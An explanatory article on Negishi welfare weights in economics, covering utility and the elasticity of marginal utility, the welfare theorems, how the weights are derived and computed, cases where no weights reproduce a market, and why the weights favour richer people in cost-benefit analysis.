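# Negishi welfare weights and AI objectives that replicate market outcomes

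## Utility, market equilibrium and weighted sums

In welfare economics, Negishi welfare weights are numbers, one for each person, that set how much that person's well-being counts in the total an imaginary planner maximizes. The weights are chosen so that the planner picks exactly the outcome a competitive market would produce. The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi introduced them in 1960. Nobody chooses the overall outcome in a competitive market, because buyers and sellers each look after themselves and prices bring their plans into line. Economists often find it easier to work with a single planner who chooses the whole outcome at once. Climate economists use Negishi weights in models that divide the world into richer and poorer regions. The same weights would describe the objective of an AI system that served several people at once and gave them what they would have got by trading with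 one another.

### Utility and the value of an extra dollar

A utility function describes numerically how well off a person is with a given bundle of goods or level of consumption. In Arrow and Debreu's *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954), the standard mathematical model of a market economy, one bundle has at least as high a utility as another exactly when the person likes it at least as well. If one bundle has a utility of 10 and another has a utility of 5, the person prefers the first, but this doesn't mean it is twice as good. Any other numbers that kept the bundles in the same order would work equally well.

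A planner who adds utilities up needs more than an order, because the sum depends on how fast each person's utility rises. The marginal utility of income is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of money. (Climate models use the marginal utility of consumption in the same role.) Applied work nearly always assumes that it falls as people get richer, and the usual formula for this is the isoelastic utility function:

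u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η) when η is not 1, and u(c) = ln c when η = 1

Here c is consumption and η is the elasticity of marginal utility. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so a one per cent rise in consumption lowers it by about η per cent, whether the person is poor or rich. At η = 1 the fraction would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it; its marginal utility, 1/c, fits the same pattern. At η = 0 marginal utility is constant, so an extra dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to a poor person.

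If two people have the same log utility function and one lives on $20,000 a year and the other on $40,000, an extra dollar adds about 1/20,000 to the poorer person's utility and half as much, about 1/40,000, to the richer person's. With a higher η, the richer person's gain is a smaller fraction of the poorer person's. The table gives this fraction for twofold and tenfold differences in income. The twofold figures come from *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, and the tenfold figures follow from the same formula.

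| η | Richer person consumes twice as much | Richer person consumes ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.056 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Freeman and Groom also use a leaky bucket to illustrate the doubling case. Suppose a government transfers money from the richer person to the poorer and loses some of it to administration. The transfer raises total utility as long as less than half is lost when η = 1, or less than three quarters when η = 2.

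η cannot be measured directly. The official UK figure, in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), is 1.0, although the same guidance cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, and four months later Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25. One method of estimating η uses income tax. If a tax schedule takes the same amount of utility from every taxpayer, then how steeply tax rises with income shows how quickly marginal utility falls. On that assumption, UK schedules give about 1.5. Surveys of life satisfaction give about 1.3. Insurance purchases give 2.19, but they reflect people's attitudes to their own risks, which may differ from their views on how society should treat rich and poor. A value between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for the UK, though the choice within that range depends a good deal on judgement.

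### What a competitive market reaches

A person's endowment is what she owns before any trade. In Arrow and Debreu's model it consists of stocks of goods and claims on the profits of firms, and she can also sell her labour. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices, together with an allocation of goods, that meets three conditions:

- Each firm chooses the production plan that earns the most profit at those prices.
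- Each consumer chooses the bundle she likes best among those she can afford out of wages, sales and dividends.
- Supply meets demand for every good, except that a surplus may remain of goods whose price is zero.

Everybody treats prices as beyond their own control.

The French economist Léon Walras had set out a system of this kind in the 1870s, but he did little more than count equations and unknowns to argue that it had a solution, as HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* recounts. Arrow and Debreu proved that a solution exists under certain conditions. Their first theorem requires each person to start with some of every good available for sale, which they called clearly unrealistic. Their second instead requires that everyone can supply some kind of labour that is useful in making things people want. Both requirements rule out the case of a person who neither owns nor can do anything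 that others will pay for. She would have no income, so her wants would not affect the market.

Economists' minimum test of an outcome is Pareto efficiency, which means that no feasible change would make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, shows how weak this test is with a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. This arrangement is efficient if no slave could gain without a loss to another slave or to the dictator. An outcome in which people starve can also be efficient, if the only way to relieve the starvation would leave some of the survivors worse off.

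The two welfare theorems connect equilibrium with efficiency. The first is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. It requires complete markets, meaning that everything people care about has a price, so it does not cover smoke from a neighbour's chimney that nobody pays for. It also requires a mild condition called local non-satiation, which means that whatever a person has, some arbitrarily small change would please her more. Hammond considers the theorem strong because it assumes so little, but weak because markets alone cannot correct an unjust initial distribution of ownership.

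Conversely, the second welfare theorem states that any Pareto efficient allocation can arise as a competitive equilibrium if a planner first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers, whose size people cannot change by working less or buying differently. This theorem requires stronger conditions than the first. People must like a mixture of two bundles at least as well as the worse of the two, their preferences must be continuous, and production must not have increasing returns to scale. Hammond also has to exclude some extreme distributions in which a small group holds nearly all the wealth. Even under these conditions, the economy may have other equilibria at the same distribution of wealth, some of them much less desirable than the one the planner intended.

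With n people, the efficient allocations typically form a set of n − 1 dimensions, which for two people is a curve. But for a fixed distribution of wealth, there are typically only finitely many equilibria. The efficient allocation a market reaches therefore depends heavily on the endowments.

### The Pareto frontier and its weights

Suppose that Ana and Ben have 100 sacks of grain between them and that both have log utility. Any division that wastes nothing is Pareto efficient, since more for one means less for the other. On a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, the pairs of utilities they could reach, including by wasting grain, fill a region. Its outer edge, which runs from upper left to lower right, is the Pareto frontier. It bulges outwards because each extra sack given to Ana adds less to her utility than the last and takes more from Ben's.

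To choose a point on the frontier a planner needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

W = α_A × u_A + α_B × u_B

The two α's are welfare weights, by which the planner multiplies Ana's and Ben's utilities. On the graph, all the points that give the same W lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and the line is steeper the larger Ana's weight is relative to Ben's. To maximize W, the planner slides this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the region. The planner chooses the point where they touch, and the line is tangent to the frontier at that point.

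One can also start from a division and find the weights that support it. Suppose Ana has 80 sacks and Ben has 20. The marginal utility of a sack is 1/80 for Ana and 1/20 for Ben, so a small transfer from Ana to Ben gains him four times the utility she loses. A planner who leaves the division alone must therefore count Ana's utility four times as heavily as Ben's. Weights of 4 to 1 thus support the 80–20 division, just as equal weights support 50–50 and weights of 1 to 4 support 20–80. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 8 to 2 would lead to the same choice as 4 to 1.

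The result is not specific to grain or logarithmic utility. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains that every Pareto efficient point maximizes some weighted sum of utilities, with no negative weights, whenever the region of attainable utilities is closed (it includes its own edge) and convex (a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it). It is enough that marginal utility never rises and that the feasible allocations form a closed, bounded and convex set. If the region is not convex, its frontier can have a dent. A point inside the dent may be efficient, but any straight line through it cuts into the region, so no weights would lead a planner to choose it.

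The converse can fail when someone's weight is zero, because the planner might then choose an outcome in which Ben, say, could have had more at no cost to Ana. Giving everyone a strictly positive weight rules this out but misses some efficient points at the extremes of the frontier. Che and colleagues capture these points too by having the planner maximize in rounds. The first round uses weights that may be zero for some people, and each later round chooses among the outcomes that tied in the one before, until a last round in which every weight is positive. For ordinary cases in the middle of the frontier, one round with positive weights is enough.

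Efficiency alone does not determine the weights. In the convex case, every efficient outcome maximizes a weighted sum of utilities for some set of weights, including outcomes that treat Ana and Ben very differently. Anyone who prefers one efficient outcome to another needs a reason other than efficiency.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The allocation that maximises an equally weighted, or utilitarian, sum of utilities depends on the units in which each person's utility is measured. If Ben's utility function is multiplied by four, he still ranks every bundle as before and buys the same things at the same prices, so the market equilibrium doesn't change. But the equal-weight planner now gives him 80 sacks instead of 50. Adding utilities makes sense only once somebody has put them on a common scale, which requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, a judgement that one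 person gains more or less from something than another does.

Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, denied that comparisons of utility between people could be scientific. He was criticising a familiar argument for redistribution. It held that people value additional income less as their income rises; that a rich person's marginal utility is therefore lower than a poor person's; and that transfers from rich to poor therefore raise total utility, if they do not harm production. Robbins thought that the second step did not follow from the first, because diminishing marginal utility concerns how one person ranks her own alternatives and does not justify a comparison between two people.

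Robbins supported this by contrasting two disputes. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, they have no comparable test. A and B may each insist on being the more satisfied, and a blood test would not measure their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claimed that members of his caste drew ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. He wrote that we might find the claim hateful but could not show that it was false.

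Robbins accepted that people compare satisfactions all the time, and that public finance in Western democracies treats people in similar circumstances as equally capable of satisfaction. He regarded this equal treatment as a convention that could be defended on grounds of convenience or moral obligation, but not of science. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod on the matter as very slender. Later evidence has not settled whether such comparisons can be scientific. The survey estimate of η mentioned above depends on one person's reported life satisfaction being comparable with another's, which Freeman and Groom list among the strong assumptions the method requires.

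An equal-weight sum therefore requires that utilities be measurable on a common scale and that a unit of utility matter equally whoever enjoys it. Most applied work also assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so that marginal utility differs between people only because their consumption differs. The theory of market equilibrium requires none of these assumptions. Robbins pointed out that a shopper weighs a sixpenny loaf against other uses of sixpence, and that nobody has to compare her satisfaction from the bread with the baker's from the money.

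A planner who adds up utilities must weight them, even if the aim is only to copy the market. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of consumers' utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income.

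## Negishi's theorem and how the weights are found

Negishi's result comes from comparing two maximization problems. In one, a planner divides all the goods in an economy among everybody. In the other, each consumer spends her own income as well as she can. The problems lead to almost the same equations, which become identical with the right weights.

### Deriving the weights

Write x_ij for the amount of good j that person i consumes, U_i for her utility function and α_i for her welfare weight. The planner maximizes the sum of α_i × U_i over all the people, and cannot hand out more of any good than there is. At the best allocation, the following holds for every person and every good she consumes:

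α_i × ∂U_i/∂x_ij = p_j

The term ∂U_i/∂x_ij is person i's marginal utility of good j, the extra utility she would get from a little more of it with the rest of her bundle unchanged. The shadow price p_j is the gain in the planner's total from one more unit of good j. If the equation did not hold, the planner could raise the total by moving some of good j from one person to another.

A consumer who takes market prices as given arrives at a similar condition:

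∂U_i/∂x_ij = λ_i × p_j

Here p_j is the market price and λ_i is her marginal utility of income. A dollar buys 1/p_j units of good j, so the condition means that her last dollar adds the same utility, λ_i, whichever good she spends it on. If the two sets of prices are the same, substituting the second equation into the first gives α_i × λ_i = 1, or

α_i = 1/λ_i

The planner's shadow prices can serve as market prices because they give everyone the same trade-offs. In the planner's allocation, everyone who consumes both grain and cloth has a ratio of marginal utilities equal to the ratio of the two goods' shadow prices. Nobody could gain by swapping one for the other at those prices. If each person had just enough income to buy the bundle the planner assigned her, she would choose that bundle herself.

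Suppose that Ana owns 95 sacks of grain and 85 rolls of cloth, while Ben owns 5 sacks and 15 rolls. Both have the utility function ln(grain) + ln(cloth), so each spends half their income on each good. There are 100 units of each good, so the two prices are equal, say $1. Ana's endowment is then worth $180 and Ben's $20. Ana trades 5 sacks for 5 of Ben's rolls, which leaves her with 90 units of each good and him with 10 of each. An extra dollar would add 1/90 to Ana's utility and 1/10 to Ben's. The Negishi weights are therefore in the ratio 90 to 10, or 0.9 and 0.1 if they sum to one.

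A planner with these weights also gives Ana 90 of each good and Ben 10, because 0.9/90 = 0.1/10. A planner with equal weights would give each of them 50 of each good. Moving from the market outcome to the equal division lowers Ana's utility by about 1.18 and raises Ben's by about 3.22. The equal-weight planner counts this as a net gain of 2.04. The Negishi planner counts a loss of 1.06 for Ana and a gain of 0.32 for Ben, so it keeps the market outcome.

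The two conditions above cover only small changes, but if utility functions are concave (roughly, if marginal utility never rises), no feasible allocation has a higher weighted total than the equilibrium. Under any alternative, person i's gain in utility is at most λ_i times the extra market value of her new bundle, because her marginal utility does not rise. Her weighted gain, which is her gain times 1/λ_i, is therefore at most the extra market value itself. The sum of these extra values over everyone cannot be positive, because the economy has no more goods than before. (If there are firms, the argument also requires that no feasible production plan be worth more at market prices than the plans that maximize profit.)

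Goeree (2023), in *Yquilibrium A Theory for (Non-) Convex Economies*, explains that with these weights an extra dollar adds the same amount to total welfare whoever receives it. In the example, Ana's 1/90 times 0.9 equals Ben's 1/10 times 0.1. The weights also cancel out the units of each person's utility. Multiplying Ben's utility function by four would divide his weight relative to Ana's by four, and the planner would choose the same allocation. The planner can thus copy the market without comparing people's utilities, which Robbins thought unscientific. Ana's weight of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that she gets more, or less, out of a sack of grain than Ben does.

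### The 1960 existence proof

Negishi used the weights in a new proof that a competitive equilibrium exists, six years after Arrow and Debreu's. He did not offer them as a view of how much people ought to count.

The proof, like Arrow and Debreu's first theorem, assumes that every consumer starts with some of every good, so she has an income whatever the prices. Her utility function must be continuous, increasing and either concave or able to be made concave by relabelling utility levels without changing their order. Firms can choose to produce nothing, but they cannot have increasing returns to scale or produce goods without inputs.

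Negishi then considered every set of weights that are zero or positive and sum to one. For two people, these sets form a line segment, with all the weight on Ana at one end and all of it on Ben at the other. For three people, they form a triangle, and the general shape is called a simplex. At each point of the simplex, the planner's problem has a solution with shadow prices. Negishi used the Kuhn–Tucker theorem, a standard result on maximization under constraints, to show that at these prices supply meets demand and every firm maximizes its profit.

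Every solution to the planner's problem thus meets two of the three conditions for an equilibrium, whatever the weights. The third condition, that each person's bundle costs exactly as much as her income, may fail. Her income here is the value of her endowment plus her share of profits, and her budget gap is that income minus the cost of her bundle. Negishi still had to show that some set of weights makes everyone's budget gap zero.

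Negishi's rule raises the weight of anyone whose income exceeds the cost of her bundle, lowers the weight of anyone whose bundle costs more than her income, and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The size of each change depends on the gap between income and cost. Together with the planner's problem, the rule maps any combination of weights, allocation and prices to a new one.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one combination belongs to the set that the mapping assigns to it. Negishi needed a theorem that covers mappings from a point to a set of points, because the planner may have several equally good allocations. The theorem applies if the mapping takes a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, the set it assigns to each point is convex and nonempty, and these sets vary without certain kinds of sudden jump. Negishi checked each of these requirements.

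At the fixed point, the rule leaves the weights unchanged. Because the rule rescales the weights, this can happen only if the gaps are all positive, all negative or all zero. But the gaps sum to zero, since the goods people receive are together worth exactly as much as the goods available. So every gap is zero, and the planner's allocation is a competitive equilibrium. Everyone's weight must also be positive, because a person with zero weight would have an income but receive nothing of value, so their gap would not be zero. Dividing the planner's condition by α_i then gives the consumer's condition, with 1/α_i as the marginal utility of income.

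For Ana and Ben, the argument reduces to finding where a straight line crosses zero. If Ana's weight is a, the planner gives her 100a units of each good, which cost $200a. Her income is $180, so her gap is 180 − 200a. The gap falls from $180 at a = 0 to −$20 at a = 1, reaching zero at a = 0.9.

### Computing the weights

Kakutani's theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point. In practice economists use a loop much like Negishi's adjustment rule:

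1. Guess a set of weights, for example equal ones.
2. Solve the planner's problem with those weights and note the shadow prices.
3. At those prices, compare the cost of each person's bundle with her income.
4. Raise the weight of anyone who underspends and lower the weight of anyone who overspends.
5. Repeat until the gaps are negligible.

In the table, Ana and Ben start with equal weights. In each round, Ana's weight moves halfway towards her share of total wealth at the current prices.

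| Round | Ana's weight | Units of each good she receives | Cost of her bundle | Her income | Budget gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | $100 | $180 | $80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 70 | $140 | $180 | $40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 80 | $160 | $180 | $20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 85 | $170 | $180 | $10 |

Each gap is also the transfer that would make the allocation a market equilibrium. In the first round, Ana would have to give Ben $80 before trading. By the second welfare theorem, every set of weights corresponds to an equilibrium with transfers, and the loop searches for the weights at which the transfers are zero.

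If Ana's weight moved all the way to her share of wealth, the loop would reach 0.9 in one round, because she and Ben have the same tastes and prices stay the same however the planner divides the goods. In general, changing the weights changes prices and therefore incomes, so the weights have to be adjusted again. GAMS's *negishi.gms* (2009), a sample program for an optimization language, has three people with different tastes, each of whom owns the entire supply of one good. With its settings, weights that start at a third each go to about 0.42, 0.30 and 0.27 after one round and 0.47, 0.29 and 0.25 after two, and settle at about 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22.

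The same program also includes a shortcut that treats the weights and prices as extra unknowns and maximizes the weighted sum over all the unknowns at once. It stores the result under the label "WRONG". The prices used to calculate incomes must be the shadow prices of the problem being solved, and an ordinary optimizer does not impose this condition.

Thomas Rutherford proposed this kind of loop as a rule of thumb, called sequential joint maximization. It worked well in large models of international environmental policy, but nobody had proved that it always would. Ermoliev, Fischer and Norkin (1996), in *On Convergence of the Sequential Joint Maximization Method for Applied Equilibrium Problems*, studied it for Cobb-Douglas utility, the kind Ana and Ben have, with which each person spends a fixed share of her income on each good. With the utilities in logarithmic form, each person's Negishi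 weight is her income, and each round of the loop calculates who receives the money that everyone spends. Ana owns 95 per cent of the grain and 85 per cent of the cloth, so she receives 90 cents of every dollar that she or Ben spends.

In an economy with exchange but no production, these proportions never change. The rounds then form a Markov chain, a process that applies the same table of proportions each round, and the weights converge if at least one person earns something from every person's spending.

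The loop can succeed where the textbook rule for adjusting prices fails. Under that rule, prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply. Ermoliev and colleagues give an example with two people and two goods. The first person owns one unit of each good but only wants the second good. The second person owns one unit of the first good and spends half of any income on each good. Under the textbook rule, the price of the first good falls without limit. Under the loop, three quarters of the second person's spending goes to the first person, and none of the first person's spending goes to the second. The second person's weight therefore shrinks to a quarter of its previous value in each round and tends to zero. In the equilibrium, the first good is free and the second person has no income.

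With production, the proportions themselves usually depend on the current weights, and Ermoliev and colleagues left open whether the loop converges in general.

### How hard the search is

An equilibrium is usually the solution to a fixed-point problem rather than a convex optimization problem. Kehoe (1991), in *Computation and Multiplicity of Equilibria*, traces two related difficulties to this: equilibria can be hard to compute, and there can be more than one. Computer scientists have since made the first difficulty precise by showing that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even when each person's utility is a sum of concave, piecewise-linear functions of the separate goods. This means it is among the hardest problems in a class that includes computing fixed points.

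Negishi's approach helps when there are few people and many goods, because it searches over weights, one per person. This is often the case in macroeconomics and finance, where a model may have two or three types of household but infinitely many goods, since grain in each year counts as a different good. *Determinacy of Equilibria in Dynamic Models With Finitely Many Consumers*, by Kehoe, Levine and Romer, uses this approach to turn a problem with infinitely many prices into one with finitely many weights.

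Echenique and Wierman's *Finding a Walrasian equilibrium is easy for a fixed number of agents* (2012) turned the same idea into an algorithm that is guaranteed to work. The algorithm divides the simplex of weights into small cells, solves the planner's problem at every corner, and labels each corner with the person who would need the largest transfer. Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result, ensures that some cell has a different person's label on each of its corners. Everyone therefore has a positive transfer at one corner of that cell. Since transfers sum to zero and change little across a small cell, they must all be close to zero. For a fixed number of people, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of goods and the precision required. But each additional person adds a dimension to the simplex, so the method is of little help in an economy with many different people.

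This algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, in which everyone's spending is close to their income. Velupillai (2005) showed that the standard computable general equilibrium model is neither computable nor constructive in the strict mathematical senses. The problem is the last step of the usual existence proofs, which goes from a sequence of better and better approximations to an exact equilibrium without giving a method for finding the limit.

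This matters in practice when budgets nearly balance a long way from the equilibrium. Kübler (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold*, describes such an economy, with two people and two goods. The first person owns 12 units of good 1 and 1 unit of good 2, and the second person owns the reverse. Each has isoelastic utility for both goods, but the utility of the good she owns more of is multiplied by 1,024. With an elasticity of marginal utility (η) of 4.5, the only equilibrium has equal weights. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the first person receives 7 per cent less of good 2 than in the equilibrium, but her spending is still within about 0.02 per cent of her income. A program that stopped when budgets balanced to within 0.1 per cent would accept those weights.

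### Searching over prices

Negishi's method also depends on concave utility functions, whereas the usual theory of equilibrium needs only the weaker condition on mixtures of bundles that the second welfare theorem uses. Goeree shows the difference with an example from the mathematician Werner Fenchel. Two people both have the utility function x + √(y + x²). Their preferences meet the weaker condition and the economy has an equilibrium, but no relabelling of utility levels makes the function concave. The frontier of attainable utilities has a dent, and maximizing a weighted sum of utilities cannot select the points in it.

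Goeree's alternative is a dual program, which solves for prices instead of quantities. It replaces each person's utility function with an indirect utility function, which gives the highest utility she could afford at given prices and income. It then finds the prices that minimize the weighted sum of these indirect utilities, while keeping the value of all goods equal to total income. The correct weights are again one over each person's marginal utility of income.

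Minimizing people's utility leads to the equilibrium prices because, at the wrong prices, people can plan to buy more than the economy contains. Suppose Ana and Ben keep their incomes of $180 and $20, while grain costs $0.50 and cloth $1.50. Ana would then plan to buy 180 sacks and 60 rolls, and Ben 20 sacks and 6⅔ rolls. Both would be better off than in equilibrium, but their plans add up to 200 sacks of grain when only 100 exist. As the price of grain rises and the price of cloth falls, both planned utilities fall. They are lowest when each good costs $1, and at those prices the plans match the supply.

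The dual program has one unknown per good, whereas the planner's problem has one for every combination of person and good, but using the dual still requires finding the weights. Goeree argues that the dual program also works in Fenchel's economy, though the proof relies on the first-order condition, which by itself doesn't distinguish a minimum from other stationary points.

To avoid that, Goeree combines the two programs by taking the utility of each person's actual bundle and subtracting the highest utility she could afford at the going prices. If she stays within her budget, the difference is at most zero, and it equals zero only if she has the best bundle she can afford. With any positive weights, the weighted sum of these differences therefore reaches zero exactly at the competitive equilibria. This removes the search for weights, but finding where the sum reaches zero is the same task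 as finding an equilibrium, so the hardness results still apply.

### Weights come from the equilibrium

Since α_i = 1/λ_i, and λ_i depends on person i's income and on all the prices, nobody can know the right weights without knowing the equilibrium. The weights come from the market outcome, so they change whenever endowments, tastes or technology do.

This is easy to overlook because the planner's problem contains only the total amounts of grain and cloth. It makes no difference to the planner who owns them, so ownership affects the answer only through the weights. If Ana gave Ben 10 sacks of grain before trading began, the market would end with 85 of each good for her and 15 for him. A planner who kept the old weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would still choose 90 and 10, and so would undo the gift. The weights that copy the new market are 0.85 and 0.15. (Here they equal shares of wealth, but with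 other utility functions they can grow faster or slower than wealth does.)

An economy may also have several equilibria, each with its own weights. Kübler's economy has three when η is 5. The weights in the table are Kübler's, and the prices and bundles follow from them.

| Weights of the two people | Price of good 1 (good 2 costs 1) | First person's bundle | Second person's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
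| 0.028 and 0.972 | 0.13 | 8.6 and 1.4 | 4.4 and 11.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 10.4 and 2.6 | 2.6 and 10.4 |
| 0.972 and 0.028 | 7.9 | 11.6 and 4.4 | 1.4 and 8.6 |

The first person owns nearly all of good 1, so her wealth rises and falls with its price. All three outcomes are efficient equilibria of the same economy with the same endowments. An instruction to "do what the market would do" therefore doesn't specify which one to choose, even though the first person does far better in the third outcome than in the first.

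A computer program's starting weights can accidentally determine which solution it finds. If the weights start exactly equal, the loop leaves them there. If the first person's weight starts slightly above a half, good 1 becomes a little more expensive, and the value of her endowment rises by more than the cost of her bundle. She then underspends, so the loop raises her weight further. With small steps, her weight ends up at 0.972. If it starts slightly below a half, it ends up at 0.028.

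It is not clear how often this happens in realistic models. Kehoe, Levine and Romer proved that in smooth economies with finitely many long-lived consumers, equilibria are locally unique for almost all endowments, so no equilibrium has others arbitrarily close to it, though there may be others further away. Kübler tests for uniqueness statistically, by computing the budget gaps at a limited number of points and fitting a model of how they vary in between. In an economy with three people and six goods, this gave a probability of 94 per cent that the equilibrium is unique for every η from 2 to 4. This figure depends on the assumption that the true function behaves like a typical draw from the fitted model, so it is weaker than a proof.

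### When no weights reproduce the market

A planner who gives everyone a positive weight always chooses a Pareto efficient allocation. So if a real market's outcome is inefficient, no set of positive weights would lead a planner to choose it from all feasible allocations. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) accordingly describes the equilibrium behind the weights in climate models as efficient only if the first welfare theorem applies.

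The condition can fail when someone has market power. Suppose Ana is the only person Ben can trade with, and she sets a price for grain and lets him decide how much to buy. The best price for her is about 1.69 rolls of cloth per sack, instead of 1. Ben then buys just under 2 sacks instead of 5. Ana ends with 93.1 sacks and 88.3 rolls, and Ben with 6.9 sacks and 11.7 rolls. Ben would still give up to 1.69 rolls per sack for a little more grain, and Ana would accept as little as 0.95, so both could gain from further trade. For a planner to divide the grain this way, Ana's weight would have to be 13.4 times Ben's, but to divide the cloth this way, it would have to be 7.5 times his. Each person has only one weight, so no planner of this kind would divide both goods this way.

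Missing markets have a similar effect. Suppose Ana harvests 90 sacks of grain in summer and 10 in winter, while Ben harvests 10 in summer and 90 in winter. They cannot store grain or borrow from each other. With log utility in each season, Ana's weight would have to be nine times Ben's to support the summer division and a ninth of his to support the winter one. Both would prefer 50 sacks in each season, but they have no market in which to trade summer grain for winter grain. Giving each person a separate weight for each season would reproduce the outcome, much as the climate model RICE gives each region a separate weight in each period. But the weighted sum would then no longer rank allocations over the whole year by a fixed weighting of Ana's well-being against Ben's.

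The third case is an externality, an effect on other people that has no price. If weaving cloth pollutes the stream that waters somebody else's grain and nobody pays for the damage, weavers make too much cloth. The growers could pay them to make a little less and leave everyone better off. A planner with any positive weights would take that gain, and so would produce less cloth than the market does.

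A planner can still copy such a market if the planning problem omits the same effects that the market does. For example, the planner could treat the amount of pollution as given when choosing how much to produce, as each weaver does. One would then look for a solution in which the assumed amount matches the actual amount. Kehoe, Levine and Romer (1990), in *On Characterizing Equilibria of Economies With Externalities and Taxes*, study equilibria as solutions to modified problems of this kind in economies with externalities or taxes. They find that it is often difficult to work out which problem a particular equilibrium solves, especially when there are several equilibria.

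Kübler uses Negishi weights in this more limited way in a model of climate change. For a given carbon tax, the weights determine how people share consumption, while firms account for the damage from their emissions only through the tax they pay. The computer then searches for weights that balance everyone's budget. Without an adequate tax, the resulting market equilibrium has too much pollution, even though every budget balances. The externality alone can also create several equilibria. Kübler gives an example with just one consumer, so the weights have no differences between people to reflect.

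## Why richer people get larger weights

If everybody has the same isoelastic utility function, consumption alone determines the Negishi weights. A person who consumes c has a marginal utility of c^(−η). Everyone faces the same prices, so her marginal utility of income is proportional to c^(−η) too. Her weight is one over that, which makes it proportional to

c^η

At η = 1.5, for example, a person who consumes ten times as much as her neighbour gets about 32 times his weight.

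| η | Weight ratio, twofold gap in consumption | Weight ratio, tenfold gap | Richer person's share of the total weight, tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | 97% |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 99% |

Changing η changes the weights but not necessarily who gets what. Suppose grain is the only good, and Ana has 90 sacks and Ben has 10. They have nothing to trade, so the market leaves them with 90 and 10 whatever η is, but the ratio of their weights is 9 at η = 1 and 81 at η = 2. A large ratio can therefore come from a high η as well as from great inequality. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimated η, which measures how fast marginal utility falls, from people's answers to hypothetical choices. The median estimates ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on whether the choices concerned risk, time, altruism or inequality. For a tenfold gap in consumption,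 the lowest median would give a weight ratio of about 4 and the highest about 16 trillion.

### The weights depend on the utility scale

The c^η rule works only if Ana and Ben have the same utility function, measured in the same units. Multiplying Ben's function by k would divide his weight by k and still leave him with 10 sacks.

With log utility and k = 1/9, Ana and Ben have equal weights. With k = 1/90, Ben's weight is ten times Ana's. A defender of the market outcome could therefore describe it as the choice of a planner who weighs everyone equally, but that description depends on the units chosen for utility.

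Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper concludes that the desires of those with the least need for goods get the greatest weight. This is right if Ana's and Ben's needs can be measured on one scale. Someone who agrees with Robbins that no scientific comparison is possible cannot say that the weights favour Ana or that they treat her and Ben equally. Whether or not their needs can be compared, each person ends up with what their endowment buys, so Ben, who owned 10 sacks, gets 10 sacks.

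### The value of a transfer

At the market outcome, an extra dollar counts equally whoever receives it, so the Negishi planner sees no gain in moving one from Ana to Ben, but it is not indifferent to larger transfers. The table shows how the planner would value transfers between Ana and Ben in the earlier economy with grain and cloth, where Ana had an income of $180 and Ben had $20. Each dollar value is the change in weighted utility divided by the weighted utility that one extra dollar adds at the market outcome.

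| Ana gives Ben | Ana's loss | Ben's gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.200 | $0.199 | −$0.001 |
| $2 | $2.01 | $1.91 | −$0.10 |
| $20 | $21.20 | $13.86 | −$7.34 |
| $80 | $105.80 | $32.19 | −$73.61 |

The net loss is tiny for small transfers, but a transfer ten times as large increases it roughly a hundredfold. A transfer from Ben to Ana would also count as a loss, of about $0.12 for the first $2, so the planner opposes redistribution in either direction.

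### Cost–benefit analysis

In a cost–benefit analysis, an economist adds up what the people who gain from a policy would pay for it and subtracts what it costs the people who lose. For small changes, the Negishi planner does the same calculation. If a small project changes person i's utility by Δu_i, her willingness to pay for it is that change converted into money, Δu_i/λ_i, which is negative if she loses. The planner's total changes by the sum of α_i × Δu_i, which equals the sum of everyone's willingness to pay because α_i = 1/λ_i.

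The usual justification for such sums is the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay the compensation. If the amounts were small, paying it would make no difference to the Negishi planner anyway.

*Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change* explains that if nobody compensates the losers, the Kaldor–Hicks approach amounts to maximizing a social welfare function with Negishi weights, which undo diminishing marginal utility. The paper applies this to the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid an increased risk of death. Richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk, so the Kaldor–Hicks approach puts a higher value on their lives.

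Yew-Kwang Ng nevertheless defends treating a dollar as a dollar when judging individual projects. In Ng's example, a project makes the rich $8 million better off and the poor $5 million worse off. If these sums are small relative to people's incomes and η = 1, an equal-weight planner would reject the project whenever the rich consume more than 1.6 times as much as the poor. Ng would accept it, then raise taxes on the rich by $7 million and subsidies to the poor by $6 million, which would leave each group $1 million better off.

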